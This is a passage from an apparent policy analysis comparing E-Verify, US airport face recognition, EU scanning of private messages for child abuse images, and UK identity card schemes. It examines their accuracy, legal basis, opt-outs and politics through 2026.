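These rates imply that about 62 of every 1,000 workers checked were unauthorised. E-Verify confirmed about 33 of them as authorised to work and issued mismatches to the other 29. It also issued mismatches to about 8 of the 938 authorised workers, so roughly one mismatch in five went to someone who was entitled to work.

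These errors fell more heavily on foreign-born workers, including naturalised citizens whose Social Security records still listed them as foreigners. The government reduced the errors in 2008 and 2009 by adding naturalisation and passport records, but Westat still concluded in 2009 that E-Verify "contributes to post-hiring discrimination against foreign-born workers". It found that most employers followed the rules, but some screened applicants, did not tell workers about mismatches, or cut the pay of workers who contested them. The evidence on hiring was more favourable. In a 2013 survey, three-quarters of users said E-Verify had made them neither more nor less willing to hire people who seemed foreign-born. Of the rest, many more had become more willing than less willing.

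Each side found support in the evaluations. Representative Lamar Smith, who sponsored a bill for a national mandate, emphasised how few authorised workers received a mismatch. Senator Charles Schumer, who wanted a biometric Social Security card instead, pointed to the 54%. Opponents of any mandate could cite both the wrong mismatches and the system's failure to detect half the people it was meant to catch. At the 2008 rate, checking all 65 million people hired in 2017 would have produced almost half a million wrong mismatches, though the real number would probably have been lower because the databases had improved.

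Adding fingerprints or face scans to E-Verify would make it harder to use someone else's papers, but it would also require the government to hold biometrics on the whole workforce, which civil liberties groups oppose. Jim Harper of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Congress in 2007 that a universal check without biometrics would increase the trade in stolen Social Security numbers.

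### What the state mandates did to employment

Economists have since used the state laws to study the effects of making E-Verify compulsory. Sarah Bohn, Magnus Lofstrom and Steven Raphael compared Arizona with a weighted combination of other states whose populations had followed similar trends. In a 2014 paper, they found that the share of Hispanic noncitizens in Arizona's population fell significantly after the law took effect. In related work, they found that more of those who stayed were self-employed, and so had no employer to run a check.

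Catalina Amuedo-Dorantes and Cynthia Bansak found in 2014 that state mandates reduced employment among people who were probably unauthorised. The mandates may also have moved some of them into industries that the laws often exempted, such as farming and food service. Pia Orrenius and Madeline Zavodny found in 2015 that hourly earnings fell among Mexican-born men who were probably unauthorised, while the earnings of US-born Hispanic men rose. More women who were probably unauthorised entered the labour force, perhaps to make up for lost family income.

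The mandates probably made illegal employment harder and less rewarding, and may have helped some legal workers who competed for the same jobs. But the surveys behind these studies don't record legal status, so the economists had to infer it from characteristics such as birthplace, citizenship and education. The first laws also took effect as the 2008 recession destroyed construction jobs, so their effects are hard to separate from the recession's, especially in Arizona.

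### Why there is still no national mandate

Supporters argue that jobs are the main reason people enter or stay in the country illegally, so enforcement should reach the employers who provide them. The headline of a 2026 Washington Examiner opinion piece summarises this argument: *Deportation hits illegal immigration supply. E-Verify hits demand*. Supporters add that honest firms are at a disadvantage while rivals can hire unauthorised workers cheaply. The policy had 70% support in July 2026, according to Rasmussen Reports' *Support for E-Verify Now at 70%*. An official told Congress in 2011 that the system could already handle every new hire in the country, so technical capacity is not the obstacle.

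Several groups that agree on little else oppose E-Verify. Small businesses dislike the paperwork and delays. Farmers fear losing workers, since about four in ten hired crop workers lack legal status. Unions worry that employers will use the check selectively against workers who complain or organise. Civil liberties groups object to the system wrongly flagging workers and to the prospect of a national identity system. Some libertarians would rather let employers hire whom they like, and argue that a mandate would push people into undeclared work, where they are easier to exploit.

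Many of these groups might accept a mandate in exchange for something else. In 2013 the Senate passed a bill that would have made verification compulsory for all employers and given most unauthorised immigrants a path to citizenship, but the House never voted on it. After losing in Whiting, the Chamber of Commerce came to support Smith's bill, with conditions, because it would have replaced differing state laws with one federal rule. Smith's bill offered no legalisation, and neither it nor its successors became law. In 2023 the House passed a border bill with an E-Verify mandate. Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, voted against the bill because of the mandate, and the Senate did not take it up.

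Republicans won both chambers of Congress and the White House in 2024, which tested this resistance again. The new Congress gave the immigration enforcement agency $45 billion to expand detention, and Senator Katie Britt of Alabama proposed a Mandatory E-Verify Act. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *Immigration Legislation and Issues in the 119th Congress* (2026), only one bill to expand the check had made formal progress by July 2026. It would require all federal contractors to "elect to participate", and it had got no further than a House committee.

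### Renewal without a decision

The 1996 act required the government to end the pilot after four years unless Congress decided otherwise. Such a sunset clause should make lawmakers reconsider a scheme before renewing it, and at first that is roughly what happened. Congress passed separate acts to extend the pilot in 2002 and 2003, and the second also expanded it. In 2008 it put the extension into a spending law that also covered disaster relief, according to the list of statutes in OMB.report's *E-Verify Program*. Since then E-Verify has mostly depended on bills needed to keep the government open. In December 2020 one of them extended it for a single week, according to *One-Week Stopgap Spending Measure Funds Government Through December 18* (2020), a note to employers from the law firm Fragomen.

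A member who votes for such a bill may have no opinion about E-Verify. Making the programme permanent would require Congress to settle whether it works well enough and whom it should bind. Renewal lets both sides postpone those questions while supporters keep the system and opponents avoid a national mandate. Even a plan to make E-Verify permanent but still voluntary failed in 2018, when the Senate blocked the wider immigration proposal that included it.

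States have written the temporary system into licensing laws, and federal agencies have written it into contracts, as if it were permanent. If it expired now, many employers would have a duty they could not carry out. Government shutdowns have already made the system unavailable for short periods. During one of them, employers still had to complete the I-9 form within three days, but the government suspended the deadline for the electronic check and gave workers more time to contest mismatches, according to the notice *E-Verify Is Currently Unavailable Due To A Government Shutdown*. Fragomen reported that the government also suspended E-Verify for several weeks during the shutdown of autumn 2025.

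Congress then extended the programme to 30 September 2026. On 2 September President Trump signed a stopgap bill that funds the government until 11 December, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins (2026). Such bills usually extend E-Verify as well. If this one did, the programme's authorisation will expire on 11 December, five days before contractors must prove that they use it, unless Congress renews it again.

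## Face recognition at American airports and borders

Two agencies in the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) scan travellers' faces. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) photographs people as they enter and leave the country, and the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) compares passengers' faces with their identity documents at airport security checkpoints. Both programmes began as pilots. Since December 2025 CBP has had the power to photograph all non-citizens, but US citizens may refuse. Any traveller may decline TSA's scan.

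### One-to-one and one-to-many matching

TSA's checkpoint cameras use one-to-one matching. The traveller hands over a driving licence or passport, a camera photographs the traveller's face, and software checks whether it matches the photo on the document. An officer used to make this comparison by eye.

One-to-many matching searches a gallery of stored photographs for the person in a live one. Before an international flight, the airline sends CBP its passenger list. CBP then gathers photographs it already has access to, from passports, visas, immigration applications and earlier border inspections. At the gate, a camera takes each passenger's picture and the software searches for a match among the people due on that flight. Keeping the gallery small makes the search faster and reduces the chance of a false match.

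Each agency uses both methods. CBP uses one-to-one matching for people who walk across a land border, because it has no passenger list for them. TSA uses one-to-many matching in Touchless ID, a fast lane for travellers who have passed its background check and signed up for face scans. *Every airport with TSA PreCheck Touchless ID* (Cudahy, 2026) lists the airports and airlines that offer it. One guide to travellers' rights said that 65 airports had ordinary checkpoint cameras, but van der Velde (2026), in *TSA's face scan is two programs*, points out that 65 is the number with Touchless ID. Hundreds of airports have the ordinary cameras, which travellers don't sign up for.

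### From an entry-exit law to cameras at the gate

The 1996 immigration act that created the E-Verify pilot also required the government to record when non-citizens left the country and match those records to their arrival records. Congress added biometrics to the requirement after 11 September 2001. CBP's *Collection of Biometric Data From Aliens* (2025), the final rule on face matching, lists eight acts passed between 1996 and 2015 as the basis for the system.

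Collecting biometrics from people arriving was fairly easy, because they already queued to see an officer. From 5 January 2004, visitors with visas had to give fingerprints and photographs at airports and seaports (DHS, 2008). But American airports generally have no secure area where officers inspect departing passengers, so in 2004 DHS authorised pilots of biometric exit checks at a limited number of ports. It warned that it might treat non-citizens who did not comply as inadmissible, so the people selected could not freely refuse.

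CBP eventually got round the problem by putting cameras at boarding gates, starting with a test in Atlanta in 2016. Airlines had reasons to help. They already had to check that passengers matched their travel documents, and some now accept a face match instead of a boarding pass. Some airlines and airports supply the cameras and staff, but CBP forbids them to keep the photographs for their own use.

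In 2018 the DHS inspector general, the department's internal watchdog, reported that CBP had confirmed the identity of only 85% of the passengers in its 2017 pilot. EPIC (2018), a privacy campaign group, highlighted the finding that US citizens had the lowest confirmation rate. That may have been because CBP held fewer photographs of citizens than of visitors it had photographed on earlier trips.

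In late 2019 DHS published a plan to make the photographs compulsory for citizens too. Senator Edward Markey and privacy groups objected, and CBP dropped the idea within days. A year later DHS issued CBP's *Collection of Biometric Data From Aliens* (2020), a proposal that covered only non-citizens. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *CBP proposes expanding biometrics collection*, it would remove both the age limits and non-citizens' ability to opt out. DHS reopened the comment period in February 2021, after a change of president, and received 320 comments in all. It finalised the proposal without substantive changes almost five years after publishing it.

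### The 2025 rule

DHS published the final rule on 27 October 2025, and it took effect on 26 December. It lets CBP photograph every non-citizen, including permanent residents, entering or leaving the country at any airport, seaport, land crossing or other authorised departure point. The rule removed the references to pilot programmes and the limit on which ports could take part. It also ended the exemptions from photographs for children under 14 and people over 79. Identity Week's *DHS issues final rule to expand biometric entry/exit* reports that diplomats and most Canadians lost their exemptions too.

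Under the rule, CBP may find that non-citizens who refuse a photograph are inadmissible or have violated the terms of their stay. CBP does not count a camera failure as a refusal. The photograph is a legal requirement for non-citizens, although officers can choose not to take one. CBP expects to need three to five years to cover all commercial airports and seaports. It may run more pilot programs for vehicles, private aircraft and people leaving on foot or by sea, but these will test how to take the photographs, since the rule has already settled whether non-citizens can refuse.

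US citizens can decline to be photographed by telling an officer or the airline's gate agent, and staff should then check their passport by hand. CBP deletes citizens' photographs within 12 hours of confirming their identity and citizenship, but can keep non-citizens' face data for up to 75 years, according to The BL:UF's *TSA's Face Scan Is Optional*. Dual nationals who present themselves as citizens of another country are treated as foreigners unless they can show that they are American.

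CBP admits that some locations have lacked adequate signs or handouts explaining the right to opt out. It also acknowledges complaints from citizens who said that staff had sent them for extra inspection, or told them they could not board, because they declined the scan. Citizens who are told at the gate that they cannot board have only a few minutes to dispute it before the plane leaves.

### The agencies' case on fraud and speed

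CBP's main argument is that a passport can be genuine while the person carrying it is an impostor. The government can see from airlines' passenger lists which names left the country, but not whether the right people used them. Matching faces to names makes it harder to travel on a borrowed passport or to fake a departure by having someone else travel in your name. CBP also wants better evidence about overstays. DHS estimated that 3.67% of visitors who came by air or sea and were due to leave in the 2022 fiscal year overstayed, or about 854,000.

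Exit matching can confirm that someone has left and catch people who overstayed as they leave, but it can't locate those who stay. CBP says its exit pilots helped it document hundreds of people who had been in the country without permission, a small number compared with the yearly overstays. The 98% match rate that CBP cites is weak evidence that the system stops fraud, because it measures how often the software recognises genuine travellers, not how often it accepts the wrong person.

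CBP has better evidence on speed. On arrival, a photograph can bring up a traveller's record without an officer scanning the passport, which leaves officers more time for questions. Face matching saves an estimated 1.25 hours each time a cruise ship unloads. But CBP estimates that the rule costs about $120 million a year and saves about $50 million, so the case for it also depends on security benefits. CBP could not quantify those benefits or the loss of privacy.

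TSA makes a similar case for its checkpoint cameras, which help an officer to spot someone using another person's licence.

### The checkpoint programme and its opt-out

TSA began experimenting with face recognition in 2017. By August 2025 it was using the technology at hundreds of airports, according to Marketplace's *Travelers aren't big fans of TSA's facial recognition program, report finds* (2025). The Record reported in May 2025 that TSA planned to extend it to 430 airports and "eventually make it mandatory". The quoted words came from a summary by Senator Jeff Merkley, who was sponsoring a bill to restrict the programme. But David Pekoske, then head of TSA, had also said in 2023 that the agency would eventually require biometrics.

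For now, TSA's stated policy is that anyone can decline a face scan and have an officer check their document instead. Miller (2026) wrote in *You don't have to let TSA scan your face* on 29 November that travellers could still do this, almost certainly without serious consequences. Travellers who know they can decline, and are willing to, can probably do so at most checkpoints.

Many travellers do not know they can refuse a face scan. The Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group founded by the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini, spent two years collecting travellers' accounts for its report *Comply to Fly?*. Hundreds of people responded from 91 airports. The University of Oxford's *Dr Joy Buolamwini and AJL Release Report on TSA's Facial Recognition Technology* (2025) reports that 99% said nobody had told them aloud that they could opt out, and half did not report seeing a sign. Marketplace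 reported that 74% had not known they could refuse.

The group recruited respondents through a campaign about the right to opt out, and people with a bad experience had more reason to respond, so these percentages do not describe travellers in general. But only an enormous bias could produce a figure of 99% if officers routinely mentioned the choice. Nextgov's *TSA's facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says* (2025) explains that TSA relies on signs to inform people, so half of respondents reporting no sign is more damaging than the 99% figure. The league asked TSA to halt the scans and to set up a complaints procedure for biometrics by December 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Report calls for halt to TSA's facial recognition experiment*.

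The opt-out also has a weak legal basis, because it is agency policy, which the agency can change without a vote in Congress. A 2023 DHS directive, 026-11, gave citizens a right to decline face recognition for most purposes outside law enforcement. In May 2025, staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal watchdog, could not establish whether the directive still applied. EPIC's *PCLOB Staff Report Recommends TSA's Facial Recognition Program Remain Voluntary* (2025) also reports that they found the DHS privacy chief had not carried out the compliance review the directive required.

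The board had studied TSA's use of face recognition for seven years. Its staff concluded that the scans must remain optional, and asked TSA to justify their benefits more clearly and make their accuracy more consistent across demographic groups. But by the time the report appeared, President Trump had dismissed the board's three Democratic members. The only remaining member, Republican Beth Williams, released the report without a board vote, according to Biometric Update's *Oversight report fuels urgency of congressional push for TSA biometrics reform*.

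Senators from both parties introduced Merkley's bill that month. Lawmakers had been trying to restrict the programme since 2023. In September 2026, Bureaucracy Times reported that the bill was still in committee (*Four Audits, One Camera, and the Grade TSA Won't Show You*).

### Accuracy and demographic differences

In January 2025 DHS published results from tests by its own scientists and programme teams. Fully operational systems, including identity checks on travellers, worked more than 99% of the time on average, according to ExecutiveGov's *Report Details Accuracy, Reliability of DHS Facial Recognition Tech*. CBP's figure in 2017 was 85%, but that also counted failures to take a usable photograph. If TSA scanned all of the roughly 2.5 million people screened at American checkpoints each day, a 1% failure rate would send about 25,000 of them to an officer for a manual check.

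Average accuracy can hide differences between groups. The most thorough federal study is a 2019 report by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which tested 189 algorithms. In one-to-one matching, many of them wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times more often than white ones. Some of the most accurate one-to-many algorithms showed no detectable gap, so the choice of software matters. CBP cites the same report for its 98% match rate. TSA's own testing found a lower match rate for Black travellers, according to The BL:UF.

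At a TSA checkpoint, a false match could let someone through on another person's licence, while a failure to match delays an honest traveller. CBP acknowledges that failed matches have improperly delayed some travellers. If the software fails to match people in one group more often, they also have more contact with officers.

### What the auditors found

The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, examined both programmes in 2020. It made recommendations only to CBP, because TSA's pilots were still too limited to judge (Biometric Update's *Facial recognition audit shows U.S. Customs has some privacy and notification work*). It found gaps in CBP's notices to travellers, and CBP had audited only one of its more than 20 airline partners for compliance with its privacy rules. The same month, the DHS inspector general criticised CBP for failing to protect 184,000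 images of travellers' faces, which a subcontractor had copied to its own network before a data breach in 2019 (Roll Call's *Privacy of biometric data in DHS hands in doubt, inspector general says* (2020)).

The inspector general announced an audit of TSA in January 2025 and told Merkley about it in a letter (DHS OIG, 2025). The audit summary came out in September 2026. *DHS watchdog finds TSA lacked oversight of vendor access* (Kimery, 2026) reports that a company supplying the checkpoint equipment could extract images of passports and driving licences without TSA's knowledge. *DHS Inspector General Finds That TSA is Not Properly Safeguarding Passenger Facial* (Cope and Ladun, 2026) reports that the inspector general found a "significant weakness" in privacy protection but classified the details. Cope and Ladun both work for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns against the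 scans. Bureaucracy Times called the overall verdict broadly favourable to TSA, but outsiders cannot check that verdict because the evidence for it is classified.

### Citizens and non-citizens

DHS finished the CBP rule for non-citizens after five years and two changes of president, but abandoned the equivalent plan for citizens in days. One possible reason is that non-citizens cannot vote in federal elections, and many of those the rule affects live abroad. Others are that Congress had ordered an exit system for non-citizens only, and that governments have wide legal powers over foreigners at the border. Still, DHS had been willing to include citizens until they objected.

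The rule for non-citizens also affects citizens, because everyone on an international flight boards through the same gate. Once an airline has installed a camera there, a citizen who doesn't want to be photographed has to notice the sign and speak up while others wait in line. Van Ark (2026) argues in *From 'Terrorizing the Other' to Securitising All* that governments tend to extend identity controls from people they consider dangerous to much larger groups. The article is not about American airports, but CBP's programme has followed that pattern among non-citizens, starting with some visa holders and expanding to everyone without US citizenship. Citizens still have the right to refuse, but the default is now to photograph them.

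Matching errors help protect the right to refuse a face scan. As long as some faces fail to match, TSA and CBP need staff to check documents by hand, and those staff can also serve people who refuse. Automation could make these manual checks slower to get. *TSA, CBP expand biometric and digital ID programs for air travel* (Liang, 2026) reported in September 2026 that TSA was introducing biometric gates. If TSA moves officers away from the ordinary lanes as the gates spread, passengers who decline the scan will wait longer, and some will accept it to catch their flight.

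## Scanning of private messages in the European Union

Some large internet companies search their European users' private messages for images of child sexual abuse. EU law permits this but does not require it. The permission began in 2021 as a temporary exemption from privacy rules, lapsed in April 2026 and came back that July. A separate proposal, which opponents call "Chat Control", would force companies to scan, but after more than four years it has not become law.

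As with E-Verify, the company decides whether to take part, and its decision affects other people. Users whose provider scans messages can opt out only by moving to another service and persuading their friends to move too.

### How the scanning works

The most established method finds images already identified as abuse. A child-protection organisation verifies an image and turns it into a "hash", a digital fingerprint from which nobody can rebuild the picture. A company then computes the hash of each image its users send and checks it against a database of known hashes. Some tools, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, can recognise an image even after small changes like resizing.

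New images have no stored fingerprint, so companies use classifiers, programs that learn from examples to estimate whether a picture shows abuse. Other programs look for grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online to abuse them. These programs search text or account data for warning signs, such as a large age gap between the two people. The European Parliament and Council's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), which sets out the current rules, requires a person to confirm any new image or suspected grooming before the company reports it.

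None of these methods can check end-to-end encrypted messages on a company's servers, because only the sender's and recipient's devices can read them. Software would have to check the messages on one of those devices, before encryption or after decryption, which is known as client-side scanning.

### The exemption from privacy law

The EU's ePrivacy Directive of 2002 protects the confidentiality of communications. It did not originally apply to webmail or messaging apps, so companies that scanned messages on these services only had to follow general data protection law. On 21 December 2020 a new legal definition brought the services under the directive, and scanning lost its legal basis. Facebook stopped scanning private messages in the EU, while Google, Microsoft and some others continued.

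Regulation 2021/1232, adopted in July 2021, suspended two articles of the directive for companies that chose to scan. It was due to end in August 2024, by which time legislators expected to have a permanent law. They had not agreed on one, so they extended the regulation to 3 April 2026.

### The proposal for compulsory scanning

The Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the permanent law on 11 May 2022. It would require online services to detect, report and remove abuse material and to detect grooming, according to the Council of the EU's *Regulation laying down rules to prevent and combat child sexual abuse* (2025). Under its main instrument, the detection order, the authorities could make a particular service scan its users' content, including encrypted messages.

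Scanning of encrypted messages met the strongest resistance. In 2021 a group of cryptography and security researchers had argued that client-side scanning amounts to bulk interception spread across every device, as anoni.net's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) recounts. Critics also worry that once every phone can check messages against a list its owner cannot see, a government could add other material to the list. Abusers could also exploit any weakness the scanning introduces, and children rely on private messages to ask adults for help.

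The Council represents national governments, and its legal service also advised that searching everyone's communications without suspicion was unlawful. *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026) reports that the legal service objected again in 2026, to a version that included voluntary scanning. In 2023 the European Parliament accepted detection orders only as a last resort, with a judge's approval and a time limit, and rejected the scanning of encrypted messages. The governments did not agree on a position until November 2025, when they dropped compulsory scanning and asked to make voluntary scanning permanent.

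Some opponents thought the governments' text would still compel scanning indirectly. *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) quotes the campaign site Reclaim the Net, which argued that the text would reward or penalise services according to whether they scanned. If that were right, many companies could be pressured into scanning without being ordered to.

The governments want to let companies scan all their users' unencrypted messages, while Parliament wants to be able to force companies to scan, but only the messages of suspects. The voluntary scheme would therefore be more intrusive than the compulsory one, the reverse of the usual pattern. An ordinary user who prefers not to be scanned would be better off under Parliament's mandate.

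### The exemption lapses and returns

In December 2025 the Commission proposed extending the exemption by two years. On 11 March 2026 Parliament voted by 458 to 103, with 63 abstentions, for a shorter and much narrower extension, until August 2027. According to the European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online*, under Parliament's version companies could have looked only for images that someone had already identified or flagged, and only among users whom a judicial authority reasonably suspected. The rapporteur, Birgit Sippel, a German social democrat, argued that narrower rules would survive a court challenge.

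The Council wanted the Commission's text unchanged, and talks failed on 16 March (Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy directive derogation fail* (2026)). On 26 March the European Parliament rejected that text by 311 votes to 228, with 92 abstentions, and the exemption expired after 3 April.

Congress has repeatedly extended E-Verify with little debate, whereas the EU's sunset clause ended the exemption. The scanning continued anyway. On 4 April Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat announced that they would keep scanning, and accused the EU of an "irresponsible failure" to give them legal certainty. Manaud reports in *Four internet giants will continue to voluntarily detect child sexual abuse material* that the Commission declined to comment on whether the scanning was legal. It did say that protecting children should not depend on companies' "autonomous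 business decisions". Meister, writing for the German digital rights site netzpolitik.org, called the scanning illegal.

On 2 July the Council adopted a text restoring the exemption until April 2028 and sent it to Parliament for a second reading. Rejecting or amending the Council's text at that stage takes an absolute majority of all members, about 360, so the 311 votes that defeated the extension in March would not have been enough. Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, describes the revival as a political manoeuvre by Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola.

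On 9 July Parliament amended the text to exclude end-to-end encrypted messages, and the amended text became Regulation 2026/1881. Parliament lost most of its other demands from March. Companies can again scan for new images and grooming without a judge first naming a suspect.

Parliament had never voted to end scanning for good, and a large majority had supported a narrower version in March. But its refusal to accept the broad version lasted less than four months. By then the companies had run their systems for years, police forces got many of their leads from those systems, and no replacement law was ready. This lock-in made a lapse look like a decision to abandon children. Supporters of a detection mandate, by contrast, had no working system to defend and had to win over divided governments.

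### What voluntary scanning has shown

The European Commission had to report on how accurate and proportionate the scanning was. Its second report, *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025), covers 2023 and 2024 and uses figures from Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo, a social app popular with teenagers.

Matching known images appears to be accurate. In 2024 Google's software flagged 1,834 items, and human reviewers rejected ten of them, or 0.54%. Meta reported an error rate of 0.12%, based on about 1,800 restored items and reversed account actions out of 1.5 million. This method would miss any wrongly accused user who never appealed. Microsoft had too little data to calculate a rate.

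Methods for detecting new images and grooming are less reliable. Yubo's moderators took no action in 13% of the cases its software flagged in 2024, down from 20% the year before. Human review catches many of these mistakes, but it also means a stranger sees private messages that turn out to be innocent.

Illegal material is also extremely rare among the items scanned. Microsoft processed about 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identified some 26,000 as abuse, roughly one in 370,000. LinkedIn processed about 24 million images and videos from the EU and found one. A classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless item in 10,000 would produce about 960,000 false alarms on Microsoft's volume, or about 37 for every real case. The accuracy of hash matching is therefore a poor argument for extending scanning to new images.

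It is harder to tell how many children the scanning has helped. Most governments get most or all of their reports from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American organisation that the companies report to. But Poland recorded 117 reports in 2023, while NCMEC listed 108,800 concerning Poland. Germany counted more than 19,000 child victims in 2024, including some whose cases did not involve the internet. Austria counted only children identified through NCMEC reports and found six in 2024, from about 18,000 reports. Finland, with fewer reports, counted 1,045 victims, though it may have used a different definition.

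Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the scanning, writes in *Chat control evaluation report* that the Commission concluded the "available data are insufficient" to judge whether the scanning is proportionate. He argues that making the exemption permanent on this evidence would be reckless. The missing data do not show that scanning is disproportionate, but EU law requires anyone who restricts a fundamental right to show that the restriction is necessary and proportionate. The gap is therefore a bigger problem for the scheme's supporters, especially if they want to make the exemption permanent.

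### The arguments over voluntary scanning

Child-protection groups argue that abuse will go undetected if companies stop scanning. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks abuse images, calls hash matching effective and privacy-preserving. Shortly before the exemption lapsed, 247 children's rights organisations condemned the coming gap as "deeply alarming and irresponsible". Many of these groups also want companies to scan for grooming, since matching known images does not help a child whom someone is manipulating now.

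The Commission has said that reports of newly created abuse material rose more than 200-fold in three years, partly because of AI, and that grooming reports rose twelvefold (CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse*). Reports also increase when companies search harder, so these figures probably exaggerate the growth in abuse. Digital Watch's *63% of global child abuse content hosted in the EU* gives another often-cited statistic, that 63% of the pages on which the Internet Watch Foundation acted in 2025 were on servers in the EU. This is a good reason to remove web pages faster, but it has little to do with private messages.

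Police make the most direct case for scanning. On the day Parliament rejected the extension, Catherine de Bolle, the head of Europol, the EU's police agency, warned of a sharp slowdown in investigations (Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse*). The reports clearly lead to investigations. But in Denmark, reports rose by 44% between 2022 and 2024 while the number of cases opened fell from 2,474 to 2,097, which suggests that police capacity may sometimes limit how many cases are opened.

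NCMEC reports concerning the EU fell from 1.34 million in 2023 to 0.95 million in 2024, and reports from messaging and email services fell by more than half. NCMEC attributes part of the drop to services that adopted end-to-end encryption and stopped scanning. This gives supporters of scanning a reason to want encrypted messages included, and the voluntary scheme will probably become less useful if they stay out.

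Privacy advocates object most to scanning the messages of people who are not under suspicion. Stefan von Raumer, president of the German Bar Association (DAV), argues that mass surveillance without suspicion does not become lawful just because companies do it voluntarily. He would allow only searches of specific suspects, for known material and with a judge's order. Markéta Gregorová, a Czech Pirate Party member who negotiates for the Greens in the European Parliament, expects the courts to strike down anything broader.

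Governments reply that targeted orders would add little because police already have other ways to investigate suspects. They also fear that detections would fall below the current level. The main disagreement is therefore about people who have not yet attracted suspicion. Finding them by scanning requires searching everyone's messages, including those of millions of innocent people.

### The talks in December 2026

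Negotiators from Parliament, the Council and the Commission have been meeting since December 2025 to agree on the permanent law. At the sixth round, on 29 September 2026, they agreed on the tasks of a new EU centre against child sexual abuse but not on the rules for private messages. Ireland, which chairs the Council until the end of the year, proposed making voluntary scanning permanent in an adapted form. Companies would write "search plans" describing their technology and safeguards, and would limit searches to parts of a service or, where possible, to individual users, according to Rudl's *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (2026). Parliament still wants targeted orders.

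A leaked German diplomatic cable of 18 November showed that the two sides were far apart. At least nine governments wanted companies to be free to search for known images, new images and grooming, and France and Hungary treated grooming as a red line. Ireland had reached compromises with Parliament's lead negotiator, the Spanish conservative Javier Zarzalejos, but the other groups' negotiators would not support the compromises. According to the cable, Ireland was thinking of involving the leaders of the political groups instead. Ireland denied contacting them.

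By June the negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out of the law. But on 1 December another leak revealed an Irish proposal to remove the explicit protection for these messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The DAV warned that this could let companies introduce client-side scanning on their own initiative, according to *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026).

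National ambassadors met on 2 December, with a new negotiating mandate for Ireland on the agenda. Before the meeting, nearly 600 security and privacy scientists had urged the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning (Breyer (2026), in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*). The negotiators hope to finish at the next round, due on 8 December, though Reuter thought this far from certain. One option is to keep voluntary scanning and add detection orders broader than those Parliament wants. Konstantin Macher of the campaign group Digitale Gesellschaft called that proposal ridiculous, because Parliament would get targeted measures on top of the mass scanning they were supposed to replace.

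In *Chat Control*, the Swedish campaigner Alexandersson (2026) cites an unnamed source in Brussels who says the Council has discussed dropping the wider law if it can make the present exemption permanent. One anonymous source is weak evidence, but the plan would fit what the governments have wanted since 2025. If the negotiators reach no deal, the exemption remains in force until 3 April 2028.

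## Identity cards and digital identity in the United Kingdom

British governments have twice planned to make people hold a state-issued identity, and abandoned the plan both times. Tony Blair's Labour government passed the Identity Cards Act in 2006, but officials had issued only about 15,000 cards when a new government repealed the Act in 2010. In September 2025 Keir Starmer's Labour government announced that everyone would need a digital identity to start a job. It dropped that requirement within four months, and Starmer's successor cancelled the whole scheme in July 2026.

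Britain had compulsory identity cards during the Second World War. Winston Churchill's government withdrew them in 1952, partly because people resented police demands to see them. Since then the British have mostly proved who they are with documents meant for other purposes, such as passports, driving licences and utility bills.

### The Identity Cards Act 2006

The 2006 Act created a National Identity Register, which was to hold fingerprints, a photograph and about 50 kinds of information on each person, along with a log of each time someone checked their identity. The card was a way to prove that its holder matched an entry on the register. Anyone who registered and then failed to report a change of address could face a penalty of up to £1,000.

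Labour's 2005 manifesto had promised to introduce cards "initially on a voluntary basis as people renew their passports". The Act did this by letting ministers "designate" a document, after which everyone who applied for it would have to register. Ministers intended to designate the passport, and they called the arrangement voluntary because nobody has to own one. Members of the House of Lords replied that people with jobs or relatives abroad cannot do without a passport. The passport rule was a conditional mandate. Because adults renew their passports every ten years, it would have put most of the population on the register without a general order to join.

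The Lords repeatedly rejected the passport link and won two concessions. Until 2010 passport applicants could decline the card, although their details would still go on the register. Ministers also gave up a power to make registration compulsory for everyone by an order, which Parliament could have approved with a single vote in each house. Doing so would now require another Act.

Ministers began with groups that had little power to object. From November 2008 the government issued cards to some foreign nationals under a separate immigration law. It then planned to require cards for staff working beyond security at Manchester and London City airports, but their unions resisted. In June 2009 a new Home Secretary, Alan Johnson, dropped the airport requirement and said that British citizens would never have to hold a card. He kept the plan to add passport applicants to the register. That November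 people in Greater Manchester could buy a card for £30 to prove their age or travel in Europe, but few wanted one.

The Conservatives and Liberal Democrats, who had both promised to abolish the scheme, formed a coalition after the May 2010 election. Their Identity Documents Act became law that December. The cards stopped being valid on 21 January 2011, and holders got no refund. In February, a Home Office minister helped shred the hard disks that had held the register.

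The coalition kept the cards for foreign nationals and called them biometric residence permits. The government has since replaced the permits with eVisas, online records that migrants use to prove their status to employers and landlords. Foreign nationals, most of whom could not vote in British general elections, thus remained subject to compulsory state identity after citizens had escaped it, much as non-citizens did at American airports.

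### Why Parliament could repeal the 2006 Act

Repeal caused little disruption because nothing depended on the cards. Benefit offices, banks and employers had kept the staff who checked other documents, and 15,000 people lost only a £30 card that did little a passport could not do. The government never designated the passport, which would have put passport applicants on the identity register. If it had done so in 2006, millions of people would have been on the register by 2010, and the passport office might have relied on it.

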